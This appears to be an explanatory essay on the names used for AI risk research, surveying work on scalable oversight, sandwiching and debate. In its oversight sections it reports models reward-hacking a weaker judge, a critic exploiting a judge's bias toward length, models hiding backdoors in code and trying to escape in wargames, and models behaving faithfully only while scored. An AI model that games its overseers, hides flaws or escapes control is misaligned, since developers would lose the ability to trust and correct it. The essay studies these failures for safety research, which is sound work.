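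Critch and Krueger don't claim to know how dangerous the bottom right box would be. Optimists can cite the treaty banning ozone-destroying chemicals, which countries signed 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, while pessimists can cite the sudden stock market crash that competing firms' trading algorithms produced on 6 May 2010. Critch and Krueger conclude only that somebody should start preparing.

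Krueger has since distinguished alignment from existential safety more bluntly. He argues that making AI slightly better at doing what people intend might mostly increase demand for it. Even perfect intent alignment might not be safe, because if everybody woke up a million times cleverer tomorrow, he says, "the world might end by noon". Some things that would make extinction less likely, such as treaties or better ways of checking a model's goals, aren't alignment.

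*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) praised these distinctions for giving people a better grip on the risks. But the term "existential safety" is ambiguous in the dictator's case. By Critch and Krueger's standard his system is safe, because humanity survives. They deliberately leave out futures in which people live but don't flourish, partly because they think most readers wouldn't expect "existential" to cover them. Bostrom, whose work they cite on this, does count a permanently ruined civilisation as an existential catastrophe. So two researchers could both say they work on existential safety but disagree about whether that includes the dictator's case.

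The word "safety" also doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022), Nate Soares calls an AGI "safe" if deploying it carries no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He thinks that getting a useful AGI below 50% is most of the difficulty, and that reducing the risk much further would then be fairly easy. But hardly anyone who heard that an AI was safe would guess that the standard allowed so much risk.

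No one can test a chatbot for existential safety, because existential safety depends on what everyone else does with their systems. Krueger seems to accept this. He suggests that researchers say what technical work they do, and keep "existential safety" for the problem that brings them together. Under this plan, the term wouldn't replace "alignment". A researcher would work *on* alignment, or on interpretability (understanding what goes on inside a model), *for the sake of* existential safety, and would have to explain how that work helps.

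### "Just call it AI safety"

*Don’t Call It AI Alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes calling the whole subject "AI safety" and the technical part "AI control". The post argues that people want an AI that won't kill them and that leaves humanity in charge of its own future, and that talk of aligning AI with human values distracts from this.

The evidence is a Twitter poll, apparently on whether people would want an AI aligned only with utilitarianism, the theory that people should bring about as much total well-being as possible. About 30% of respondents said yes. The author guessed that over two thirds of respondents were effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, or similar people. In a 2019 survey, 70% of effective altruists called themselves utilitarians. If both figures apply, at least 47% of respondents were utilitarians,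 so at least 17% were utilitarians who voted no. This is a rough calculation about one person's followers, but it suggests that people may not want a powerful machine to act on a moral theory even if they believe it.

A commenter who had written a paper on these definitions with Issa Rice answered that control and alignment are different. Control means keeping the ability to stop AI systems or limiting what they can do. Alignment means designing them to produce "all and only the outcomes their creators want". A bank that suspects its cashier can exert control by installing cameras and locking the drawers, while hiring an honest cashier is more like alignment. If researchers called the whole technical problem "control", they would have no name for the attempt to design AI systems that produce what their creators want.

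The same commenter quoted Rob Bensinger, who favours "AGI existential safety" as the name for making the arrival of AGI go well. He thinks "AI alignment" is a good though imperfect name for the technical side.

Another commenter observed that "safety" misleads people too. An AI guaranteed never to conquer humanity might still kill thousands of people every year, and the public would be angry to learn that its makers had called it safe. The commenter suggested three terms instead. "Misalignment" would mean that an AI doesn't do what it is meant to do, like an image generator that draws a hand with six fingers. "AI safety" would mean making sure that misalignment does no serious harm, and "AI X-risk safety" would mean making sure that AI doesn't destroy or conquer humanity. The commenter thought each problem was an easier part of the one before.

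The ladder works well for the six-fingers example but not for the dictator example. The dictator's system does what it is meant to do, so there is no misalignment for "safety" to make harmless, but he could still order it to start a war that kills everyone. One researcher who replied to Krueger knowingly accepts this sort of result. He points out that "nuclear weapons safety" means preventing accidents and excludes the deliberate launch of a missile, even though a launch isn't safe for anybody. Such a definition is workable for specialists but probably not for newspaper readers.

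### AI notkilleveryoneism

According to *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, Yudkowsky coined "notkilleveryoneism" after others had taken over "AI safety" and "AI alignment". The word means the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. MIRI (2023) carried a post about a kind of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)" problem, with the old word in brackets for readers who didn't know the new one.

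The clumsiness of "notkilleveryoneism" is useful because no company would use the word to advertise a model that writes better summaries. Without needing a definition, the word also distinguishes the risk that AI kills everyone from biased hiring software, rude chatbots and programs that crash.

But the word isn't as literal as it looks. *Response to nostalgebraist* quotes the blogger nostalgebraist's complaint that the people who use it "do not mean" what an ordinary person would mean by it. Nostalgebraist points out that we are all going to die anyway, probably of old age, and that many of those people also care about who or what inhabits the universe in a million years, which the word doesn't mention. The response argues that there can be more than one reason to solve a problem, and that it's fine to start with the one everybody understands: people don't want machines to murder them or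 their children.

A commenter under the same post raised a more damaging objection. He thought an AI takeover would probably not kill everyone, because the AI might care about people slightly or have some reason to bargain, although he saw a substantial chance of at least a billion deaths. He compared the name to calling opposition to Vladimir Putin "Putin not-kill-everybody-in-US-ism". Someone might work on limiting Putin's power because they feared a war that killed ten million people, but that name would wrongly suggest that they expected him to kill every American.

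"Notkilleveryoneism" is therefore a poor fit for a takeover with survivors. If an AI killed two billion people and kept the rest in comfortable reservations, notkilleveryoneism would have succeeded. The dictator's victims would also be all right by this standard. *AI Notkilleveryoneism*, a short note from May 2023, reports that it had become acceptable to say that AI might kill us all, but that it still felt weird to say the stakes could be even higher.

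Because "notkilleveryoneism" is a joke, a civil servant can't easily put it in the title of a budget line. Critics on the forums argue that journalists who came across the term would take the researchers less seriously, at a time when the researchers badly need to persuade outsiders.

### What happened to the earlier names

The people who worry about AI and extinction have changed the name of their subject several times, and mostly to escape the same problem.

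"Friendly AI" was already confusing. In a 2025 discussion on Language Log (2025), a linguistics blog, one reader recalled that Yudkowsky's "friendly" had meant something rather different from the ordinary word. (In the same discussion, another reader was explaining that garages align wheels and not tyres.)

In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger writes that people in the field adopted "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an attempt to make their concern respectable by stretching it to cover things like keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and he thinks it partly worked. Yarin Gal, his fellow research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute, used "AI safety" for his own work but not "AI existential safety", which others had by then popularised to recover the meaning that "AI safety" had lost. According to Krueger, some had also started using "alignment" at about the same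 time, to name the specific problem of a superintelligent machine that kills everyone in pursuit of the wrong goals.

The meaning of "alignment" then broadened too. Soares wrote on 7 October 2022 that he usually told people he cared about "alignment", but that the word was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and he might need another one soon. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November of that year, so this change had begun before most of the public had used a chatbot.

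Krueger says people now again use "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety, although the International AI Safety Report covers a much wider range of harms. Political opponents have also associated the phrase with "wokeness", which led some institutions to rebrand their work as "AI security".

There are two explanations for why this keeps happening. According to *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, outsiders with smaller worries take each name because they want its intellectual authority, and the people who used it first move to a new one. In Krueger's account of "AI safety", insiders broadened the name themselves to gain allies. An ugly or frightening new name might keep outsiders away, but it can't stop insiders from softening it to get government funding.

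Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* adds a third cause, that the problem became useful to solve. He recalls that GPT-3 could already do much of what ChatGPT later did, but only for people who knew how to prime it. To get the French for "apple", for example, they could type a list of fruits with their translations and leave the last translation blank for the model to fill in. Alignment techniques got the model to act as if it wanted to follow instructions, which turned it into a product. Almost overnight, a problem that most AI researchers had dismissed became central to their work. They began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want, which includes teaching the models things they don't know.

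Others would say that much of this was never alignment. A commenter on *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* expected most people outside the AI companies to agree that getting GPT to understand and follow instructions better is capability work. The commenter had first defended the claim that alignment simply means reducing existential risk, then admitted to retreating to the weaker claim that some of what OpenAI calls alignment isn't. A different term would not have prevented this argument. If researchers had called the subject "aimability" in 2014, OpenAI could have said in 2022 that it had made GPT-3 more aimable, with a better claim to that word than it had to "alignment".

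A new name would probably drift in meaning too. People already use "existential" loosely, as when they call a rise in rent an existential threat to a restaurant. "Delegation" hasn't drifted much, perhaps because few people use it in this sense. "Notkilleveryoneism" would probably hold its meaning best, but only because most institutions would refuse to use it. The history suggests that any name appealing enough to win a small field money and recruits will also attract people who want to apply it to their own work.

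Some words keep a fixed meaning despite commercial pressure. "Organic" on a carton of eggs, for example, has a legal definition, and inspectors visit the farm. Nobody checks research papers for misuse of "alignment", but a conference or funder could require a definition in everything it accepts. That requirement would work as well for "alignment" as for a replacement term.

### The case for keeping the word

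The best argument for keeping "alignment" is that the problems it covers, though different, are connected. A paper on how to read a model's internal reasoning may help one researcher catch a deceptive system and another fix an unreliable one. A broad label helps both of them find that paper, just as "ethics" helps people who study quite different moral questions find each other's work. If researchers split the field into aimability, goalcraft and existential safety, they would soon want a word that covers all three.

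Adding a qualifier is also much easier than replacing the noun. Readers who know "alignment" can guess roughly what "intent alignment" means, but they would have to look up "aimability" and then work out whether it differs from what other people call intent alignment. A replacement helps only if nearly everybody switches. Until then, readers have one more term to translate, and people who search for the new name will miss work published under the old one.

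Jha and colleagues recommend qualified terms for similar reasons, but not all qualifiers are good. Krueger recalls that people once distinguished "short-term safety" from "long-term safety". The labels grouped AI ethics with self-driving cars, although hardly anyone worked on both, and they assumed that any danger of extinction was far away, which may turn out to be wrong. Even "intent alignment" can be unclear, since Krueger himself sometimes uses it for an AI that *behaves* as intended. A qualifier works best when it states the target, as "alignment with the user's instructions" does, and doesn't depend on a prediction or on the reader knowing who coined it.

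The strongest practical argument for keeping the word is that institutions already use it, so a PhD student who needs a salary can find research, employers and funders by searching for one term. Researchers publish on the Alignment Forum, and Anthropic has an Alignment Science team. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit critical of how much money goes to fears about superintelligence, reports that OpenAI has offered grants for the "alignment and safety" of superhuman systems since 2023, and that the charitable funder Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. Britain's AI Security Institute, which dropped "safety" from its own name, supports a programme called the Alignment Project together with Canada's AI Safety Institute, companies, investors and charities.

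None of that shows that the word is good. MIRI switched from "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" in its drafts within a month in 2014, which was easy because so few people were involved. The funding that makes "alignment" hard to abandon also weakens the case for keeping it in one respect, because applicants for alignment grants have a reason to describe whatever they were already doing as alignment, which helps to blur the term. A funder can limit this by specifying the problem it wants solved, and would have to do the same if the grant were for existential safety.

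On balance, the narrower terms are more useful as additions than as replacements. "Existential safety" refers to a danger that perfect alignment might not remove, and "goalcraft" refers to a choice that technical papers often skip. Neither can replace "intent alignment", which describes a property that a researcher might find in a particular machine.

### How often do people use the word?

Counts of published papers could show whether "alignment" is displacing "AI safety", or whether any of the newer terms is catching on, but the counts researchers have made mostly measure something else.

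In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) analysed the literature on AI safety statistically and found a significant increase in research from 2015. They treated value alignment as one topic within AI safety and judged it the most important in the long term. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) also dates the start of serious publishing on value alignment to about 2015, with a generally rising trend since then. The reviewers screened the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of 172 papers and analysed 85 of the papers in full.

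Both results fit Krueger's dates, but they show that a subject grew, not that people preferred one name for it. The reviewers chose papers by topic, and 85 papers over a decade are too few to reveal much about a field's vocabulary.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* began with 576 papers and kept 94. It discarded papers that mentioned "value alignment" only in passing, but it also kept the sample small because the researchers lacked the time to annotate more. We can't tell from these totals how many papers it dropped for each reason, so we can't use them to measure how loosely people use the phrase.

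A better count is possible. For their review of how people and AI adapt to each other, Shen and colleagues gathered 34,190 papers published between 2019 and January 2024, mainly from the big conferences on machine learning, language processing and human-computer interaction. Somebody could search a similar collection for terms such as "AI safety", "alignment" and "existential safety", then divide each term's yearly total by the number of papers published that year, because the conferences have grown. Two people would also have to read a sample and record what each writer meant by the term. Otherwise, a rise in "alignment" could reflect more research on preventing an AI takeover or on teaching chatbots to write better emails.

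## What would "scalable oversight" keep and leave out?

Someone who finds "alignment" too vague might want to name the field after a problem that researchers can test. The most likely candidate is "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks whose results people can't reliably judge without help.

Suppose a company uses human feedback to train an AI system to translate its contracts into Japanese. A manager scores each translation, and the system learns to produce more of the kinds she scores highly. But she doesn't read Japanese. She can see whether a translation looks neat and is about the right length, but not whether clause 7 still means what it meant in English. The system therefore learns to produce translations that look right to her. Many of these will also be accurate, but when an inaccurate translation looks better to her than an accurate one, the training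 favours the inaccurate one.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. ("RLAIF" is RLHF with an AI system in place of the human raters.) They trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge, and used the correct answers only to check the judge's scores, not for training. The scores kept rising, but the share of correct solutions rose at first and then fell, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

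### From too little time to too little skill

"Scalable oversight" originally referred to a milder problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed it among five practical problems, illustrated with an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot's owner would spend a few hours inspecting and scoring each cleaned office. Nobody has time for that during training, so the robot has to learn from signs that are easier to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything.

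They mainly suggested letting the robot see its true score on a small fraction of its attempts and learn which easily observed signs predict that score. As a first experiment, they proposed giving a program its score on a random 10% of its attempts at balancing a pole on a cart, to see whether it learned nearly as fast as it would with every score. In this version of the problem, the manager can read Japanese but has time to check only one translation in a hundred.

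*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defined the problem as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". It is as if the manager could no longer read Japanese, so more hours wouldn't help her. The paper, written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, cited the 2016 paper for the idea. Amodei and Olah co-wrote both.

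The meaning changed gradually. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) uses both meanings on one page. It begins with designers' limited resources, then says that with artificial general intelligence the issue becomes safety rather than effort, because people may be unable to tell whether the system is deceiving them. Later writers have attributed the new meaning to the older paper by Amodei and colleagues. *The Oversight Game* (2025), for instance, cites that paper for the problem of supervising systems that can do more than their evaluators can assess.

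Anthropic has used "scalable oversight" for both difficulties at once. In a forum exchange, one participant said he found a separate word, "camouflage", useful in explaining the subject and thought his own usage slightly better, but doubted that getting everybody to change was worth the effort. The word "scalable" has also caused confusion, and another forum user had to explain that it refers to extending human oversight to systems with more than human ability, and doesn't necessarily mean that more computing power produces more alignment.

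The original problem remains. An AI system that does research can produce more code and experiments than anyone can read, even if a person could understand each piece. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which gives both definitions, reports finding no literature on scaling *human* oversight to that volume of output. A researcher searching for such work under "scalable oversight" would mostly find work on the newer problem.

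### Sandwiching

It's hard to practise supervising machines that are cleverer than people, because no such machine exists. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this called "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, and the experts then mark the results. In the translation example, the manager would question the system until she was satisfied, and a professional translator would then tell the researchers whether she was right to be satisfied.

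Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with a chatbot of 52 billion parameters. One group of participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of practice exam questions in many subjects. The other answered questions from QuALITY, a test about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, and had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the whole story. Both groups could ask the chatbot anything.

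| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, with the best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the chatbot, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The vote gave more weight to answers people were more confident in. Participants found several good ways of handling an unreliable assistant. Some asked about each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation in between, so that one mistake couldn't influence the chatbot's next answer. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and checked it against the text.

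The experiment was a proof of concept, and Bowman and colleagues made it easier than the real problem in some ways. They showed participants the correct answer after every question, which a supervisor of a superhuman system would never see. They used existing answer keys in place of experts and did not retrain the chatbot. They also excluded one of the five people in each of the two groups, because both of those people did better alone than the chatbot did (one scored 84% on the exam questions). The design needs people who know less than the model, but removing the strongest participants makes it harder to notice when the model doesn't help.

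The participants' confidence is more troubling. On the exam questions, the chatbot's help raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, more than it raised their accuracy. Even when the four voters' combined confidence was at the maximum, they were wrong about one time in five. The manager may get better translations but also hesitate less before signing a bad contract.

### Two models and a judge

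Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a more ambitious method, debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either picks a winner. For example, one system might defend the Japanese translation while the other points out that the English contract gives the tenant 30 days to leave and the Japanese one gives 13. The manager can compare the numerals without knowing any Japanese. It's often easier to check a mistake that somebody has pointed out than to find it.

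Developers can then train both systems to win. If a false claim is harder to defend against a good opponent than a true one, the training should favour honesty, even though neither system is rewarded for honesty itself. Bowman's 2023 slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, end with two open questions about that condition: whether the simplest argument for a true answer might be too complex for any judge, and whether people might have blind spots that training can't remove.

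The slides also report an early success at New York University. Experienced human debaters, mostly from the university's debate team, argued about stories that the judges could read only in excerpts the debaters chose. The judges got 84% of the answers right, significantly better than with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. But the debaters helped partly by finding the right passage in a story the judges couldn't read in full. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the text.

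### How big a gap can oversight cover?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how far ahead of its overseer a system can be before oversight fails. They borrowed the Elo ratings that chess players use. If an overseer has rating *E*<sub>G</sub> at some game and the system it oversees has rating *E*<sub>H</sub>, the overseer's chance of winning is

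*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400))

An overseer 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues took each model's rating from Chatbot Arena. They then worked out how good each model was as an overseer and as an opponent in four games:

- *Mafia*, in which five villagers try to identify one secret killer by talking.
- *Debate*, in which the judge is the overseer.
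- *Backdoor code*, in which one model hides a flaw in a program and another reviews the program.
- *Wargames*, in which a model at a fictional AI company tries to escape, another tries to stop it, and a third narrates what happens.

Greater general ability doesn't always bring greater skill at a particular game. In noughts and crosses, for example, a cleverer player gains nothing once both sides play perfectly. The researchers therefore fitted a separate line for each role to show how fast skill at the game rises with general ability.

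They also considered oversight in stages. A trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Every stage has to work, so two stages with an 80% chance each succeed together only 64% of the time. But each stage is easier when the gap in ability is smaller, so in some games several small stages work better than one large one. They estimated the following chances of success for a total gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of stages.

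| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's much better result isn't directly comparable with those of the other three games, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, while a player who acted at random in the other games would almost never win. More encouragingly for debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at fooling them. In the code game, extra ability helped the attackers more than the reviewers, though mainly because more capable attackers more often wrote a back door that worked, not because they hid it better.

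These figures are poor estimates of the chance of controlling a superintelligence. The models misbehaved because the researchers had told them to, and a model that describes an escape to a narrator may not be able to carry one out. The calculation also treats the stages as independent, although an error at one stage could easily cause another at the next. It is useful because it attaches a failure rate to the vague hope that weaker systems can supervise stronger ones step by step.

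### Results from 2026

The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues also included debate. The same model learned to play both a solver and a critic, and the weaker judge read the critic's objections before deciding. At its peak, the model trained this way solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% for one trained without a critic. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap. More importantly, the debate-trained model's accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Developers need this stability on tasks without an answer key, because they can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

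But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge gave too much weight to length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting objections to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

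Elasky and colleagues tested debate with five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles, and it significantly improved the judge's verdicts in three. Debate helped when the model acting as critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique did as well as a full exchange. They caution that, with only five pairs tested, this is still a promising hypothesis.

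People may judge debates better than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between two statements about obscure science and technology, such as the safety of "mirror life". They arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while advice from a single model didn't improve it. When several people judged a debate and the researchers weighted their votes, accuracy reached 65.3%.

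AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, though that drop may have been chance. These results are a problem for anyone who hopes to automate the judge as well. The human result of 57.6% isn't far above a coin toss, so it is clearer evidence that debate can correct a false belief than that people could rely on the verdict.

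*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes an alternative to debate in which models work through their disagreement together instead of trying to beat each other. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judges by about 6% but made stronger judges slightly worse. None of these methods is yet standard practice, and *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

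### Why someone might prefer the term

All these experiments produce a score that people can accept without agreeing on what humanity values or whether a language model can want anything. A researcher who expects AI to seize power and one who finds the idea silly can agree that the judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58%.

The term is also hard to misuse in an advertisement. A company can call its chatbot "aligned", but it would be unlikely to call it "scalably overseen", because people would ask who oversaw it. "Oversight" describes something people do, so the term keeps attention on the people doing it.

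Yet Bowman, who led the sandwiching study, didn't offer "scalable oversight" as a substitute when the Stanford linguist Chris Potts pressed him on "alignment" three months later. In *Podcast episode* (Potts, 2023), Potts called "AI alignment" the most confusing rhetorical situation and asked what it meant. Bowman agreed that people use the word in several senses, loaded in different ways, but said it had a useful technical meaning, which he was willing to use in some settings.

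Bowman explained alignment by dividing the work of building an AI system into two parts. One part teaches the model how language and the world work, and the other, alignment, teaches it what its makers want. Potts objected that this was "a weird and confusing branding for something we all do", which is improve systems. Bowman replied that some improvements make a system more capable in general. He thought the word was most useful for discussing future systems, where one can imagine a machine that is fully able to do what you want but doesn't do it.

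Potts also complained that "alignment" doesn't specify whom a system is aligned with. Bowman said researchers often treat "technical alignment" as the problem of making a system do what "we" want, for any definition of "we", and leave the choice of "we" to AI governance. He wasn't sure he completely agreed with that division, though he thought the technical part was hard and probably valuable. He had already named his own group the NYU Alignment Research Group.

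### What supervision doesn't cover

Scalable oversight helps a judge reach the right answer, but it doesn't determine who should be the judge. If the manager wants a contract that tricks Japanese tenants out of their deposits, better oversight will help her get it. The dictator from the previous section could use debate to make sure his surveillance system never hid anything from him.

Some questions also have no agreed correct answer. Two models could usefully debate whether the father on the ventilator still responds to sound, and his doctors could later find out which was right. If the models debated whether to stop his treatment, nobody could score the judge, because the father's son and daughter would disagree about the correct verdict. Definitions of scalable oversight also bring values back in. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how judges' existing beliefs can distort such methods,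 describes the aim of the research as keeping systems "reliably aligned with human values and intentions".

Supervising the work also doesn't reveal why a system did it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* treats supervising systems smarter than people as "outer alignment". Researchers usually distinguish this from "inner alignment", which concerns the goal a model learns in training. Even if a perfect judge approves every translation, the system may have learned to translate faithfully only while somebody is scoring it.

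Kenton and colleagues came close to addressing this issue when they told a model to behave badly and then trained it. The training overcame the instruction, and accuracy rose more with debate than without it. This is encouraging about behaviour, but an instruction the researchers wrote is a poor substitute for a goal that a model has acquired on its own and is hiding. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a developer's claim that a model is aligned rests largely on the developer's own judgement. Better judges would improve the evidence for that claim but wouldn't prove it.

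After training, the company also has to monitor what the system does. Some researchers count this as scalable oversight, as the wargames in the study by Engels and colleagues suggest, but it requires more than good judgement. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents they monitor, and that monitoring finds problems but doesn't itself prevent them. OpenAI's staff had noticed warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but somebody still had to understand them and act.

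The judge in these experiments also sees one answer at a time. A news feed could show only articles that a careful reader would approve and still, over a year, leave its users angrier and worse informed. An overseer could in principle study the whole year, but that would be social research, and two models arguing about a single article can't do that research.

People who write about governance already use "oversight" in other senses. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) uses "scalable oversight" for reflective and ethical abilities spread through society, so that people in many roles notice when a system needs attention. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that human oversight can become symbolic, giving an illusion of control and making scapegoats of individual overseers. A minister told that a company has solved scalable oversight may picture a trained person ready to press a stop button,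 when the company might mean only that its judges did better on mathematics problems.

### Krueger's doubts

David Krueger has a more basic objection to the research. In a forum post, *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, he discusses a common example of why people need it, an AI chief executive. No company's board could check all of its decisions unaided. Krueger argues that people shouldn't build such a system. He thinks they should use AI for simpler tasks that they can competently judge without help from other AI, and try to reach broad agreement against anything more ambitious.

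If he is right, methods for training AI on tasks beyond human judgement mostly make AI more capable. He grants that somebody else may develop them anyway, but thinks researchers should be extremely cautious about using that as an excuse, since one person's refusal can sometimes change what a field finds acceptable. He does see one good use for the methods, which is that a company could judge a system both with and without AI assistance and release it only if both judgements were favourable.

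Krueger's main worry is circularity. If the argument that a system is safe depends on the safety of the AI assistant that helped check it, somebody has to show that the assistant was safe, and he doesn't think anyone has. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which used AI feedback to train a chatbot, states much the same condition, that AI supervision can work for powerful systems only if the supervisor's ability keeps up and it stays aligned. The step-by-step scheme that Engels and colleagues analysed also begins with a model that people already trust.

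The obvious reply to Krueger is to start with a system weak enough for people to check. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that people can find the faults in systems less smart than themselves by reading what those systems did. This is only a partial answer, because people can check a system's behaviour only where they look, and each later stage adds another chance of failure.

One commenter disagreed with Krueger about where the danger comes from. He thinks the risk depends much more on how clever a system is than on whether it has been given a complicated job. If companies keep building cleverer models but train them only on tasks with easily measured results, he argued, the models will become very good at manipulating measurements. He would rather stop companies from building models that clever, but if that fails, he thinks people will probably need aligned systems that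 can do complicated work. Krueger replied that the two kinds of restraint don't conflict, and that a world worried enough to achieve one would probably achieve the other.

Another commenter accepted much of Krueger's concern but gave a commercial reason for it. Companies that want superhuman AI will need superhuman training methods, the commenter argued, so they have a strong incentive to develop them, and safety researchers could work on something companies would neglect. A third pointed out that Krueger's plan would require AI to learn from fewer human judgements, which is also an advance in capability.

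Krueger's objection is a strong argument against calling all such research "safety", but a weaker one against doing the research, because companies are already training agents on work that no one reads in full. The term "scalable oversight" would still have the same problem as "alignment", because a method that lets a weak judge train a strong model would be worth a great deal of money to a company with no interest in safety.

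### The name of a part

The term "scalable oversight" is already used loosely. *Constitutional AI* describes ordinary RLHF as a step towards scaled supervision because the reward comes from an AI model of people's preferences, and by that standard almost every chatbot has had some scaled supervision. The forum post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* puts "scalable oversight" in a "broad bucket" with improved versions of RLHF and repeated attempts to make things work. Scalable oversight has been in use for years if the term means AI help with feedback, but if it means debate and similar protocols, *Comprehension Audits* could find no leading company using it in production.

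Researchers list scalable oversight, even in its precise sense, as one area of work among several. *Can we safely automate alignment research* mentions it alongside research on how training generalises, how to make models transparent, and how to detect scheming. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) treats scalable oversight and generalisation as the two leading candidates for training AI to do reliable work that is hard to check. Generalisation here means that a model trained on tasks people can judge also behaves well on tasks they can't. If that worked well enough, the manager could train the system on languages she reads and trust it with Japanese, achieving alignment with hardly any scalable oversight.

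There are signs that alignment can improve without scalable oversight. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. It would be odd to call this progress in scalable oversight if AI companies weren't using scalable oversight methods.

"Scalable oversight" can name a research programme, and does it better than "alignment" if writers specify whether the judge lacks time or skill, but it can't name the field. Bowman and colleagues describe scalable oversight techniques as ways of improving a model's alignment, meaning its readiness to use its abilities for the tasks and goals people choose. Without the word "alignment" or some equivalent, they could still have reported how many exam questions their participants got right, but they would have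 had no name for what the supervision was supposed to achieve.

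## What would "responsible AI" keep and leave out?

"Responsible AI" covers the principles and practices meant to keep the development and use of AI fair, accountable, transparent and lawful. Alignment describes the AI system itself, while only people and organisations can be responsible for that system. Someone who prefers "responsible AI" to "alignment" wants to talk less about a system's goals and more about who built, bought and checked it, and what happens to the people it harms.

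Suppose a supermarket chain buys a program that ranks applicants for store manager jobs. The vendor trained it on ten years of the chain's hiring decisions. The chain often rejected applicants with gaps in their employment, so the program gives a low score to a woman who spent two years looking after her mother. It predicts whom the chain would have hired, which is what the chain asked for. Anyone who judged the program only by its operator's wishes would find nothing wrong with it.

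### What the principles cover

The best-known statement of these duties is the OECD's *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries, and this was the first standard on AI that governments agreed with one another. It promotes "the responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". The OECD sets out five principles:

- economic growth that benefits everyone, protects the environment and improves people's lives
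- respect for the law, democracy and human rights, which covers fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The OECD calls on everyone involved with a system to apply these principles according to their role. For example, the vendor could document which hiring decisions went into the program, and the supermarket could tell applicants that it uses the program. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* describes a 2024 update that put more emphasis on safety, privacy, intellectual property and the integrity of information. By then, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the principles.

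People often use "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI" interchangeably, but in the OECD's phrase "trustworthy" describes the system and "responsible" describes the people in charge of it. A ranking program might be accurate and secure for store managers, but the chain could still use it irresponsibly by applying it to pharmacists, whose applications it wasn't trained on. AI ethics is a field of research and criticism. An ethicist might conclude that employers shouldn't predict people's careers from their CVs at all, while a company's responsible AI team usually starts work after somebody has decided to buy the program.

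In 2023 the US standards agency, NIST, published a risk management framework that lists what makes an AI system trustworthy. The system should be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful biases managed. Engineers can test the program itself for most of these properties. Accountability is the exception because a program can't pay compensation or lose its job, so that requirement has to apply to people.

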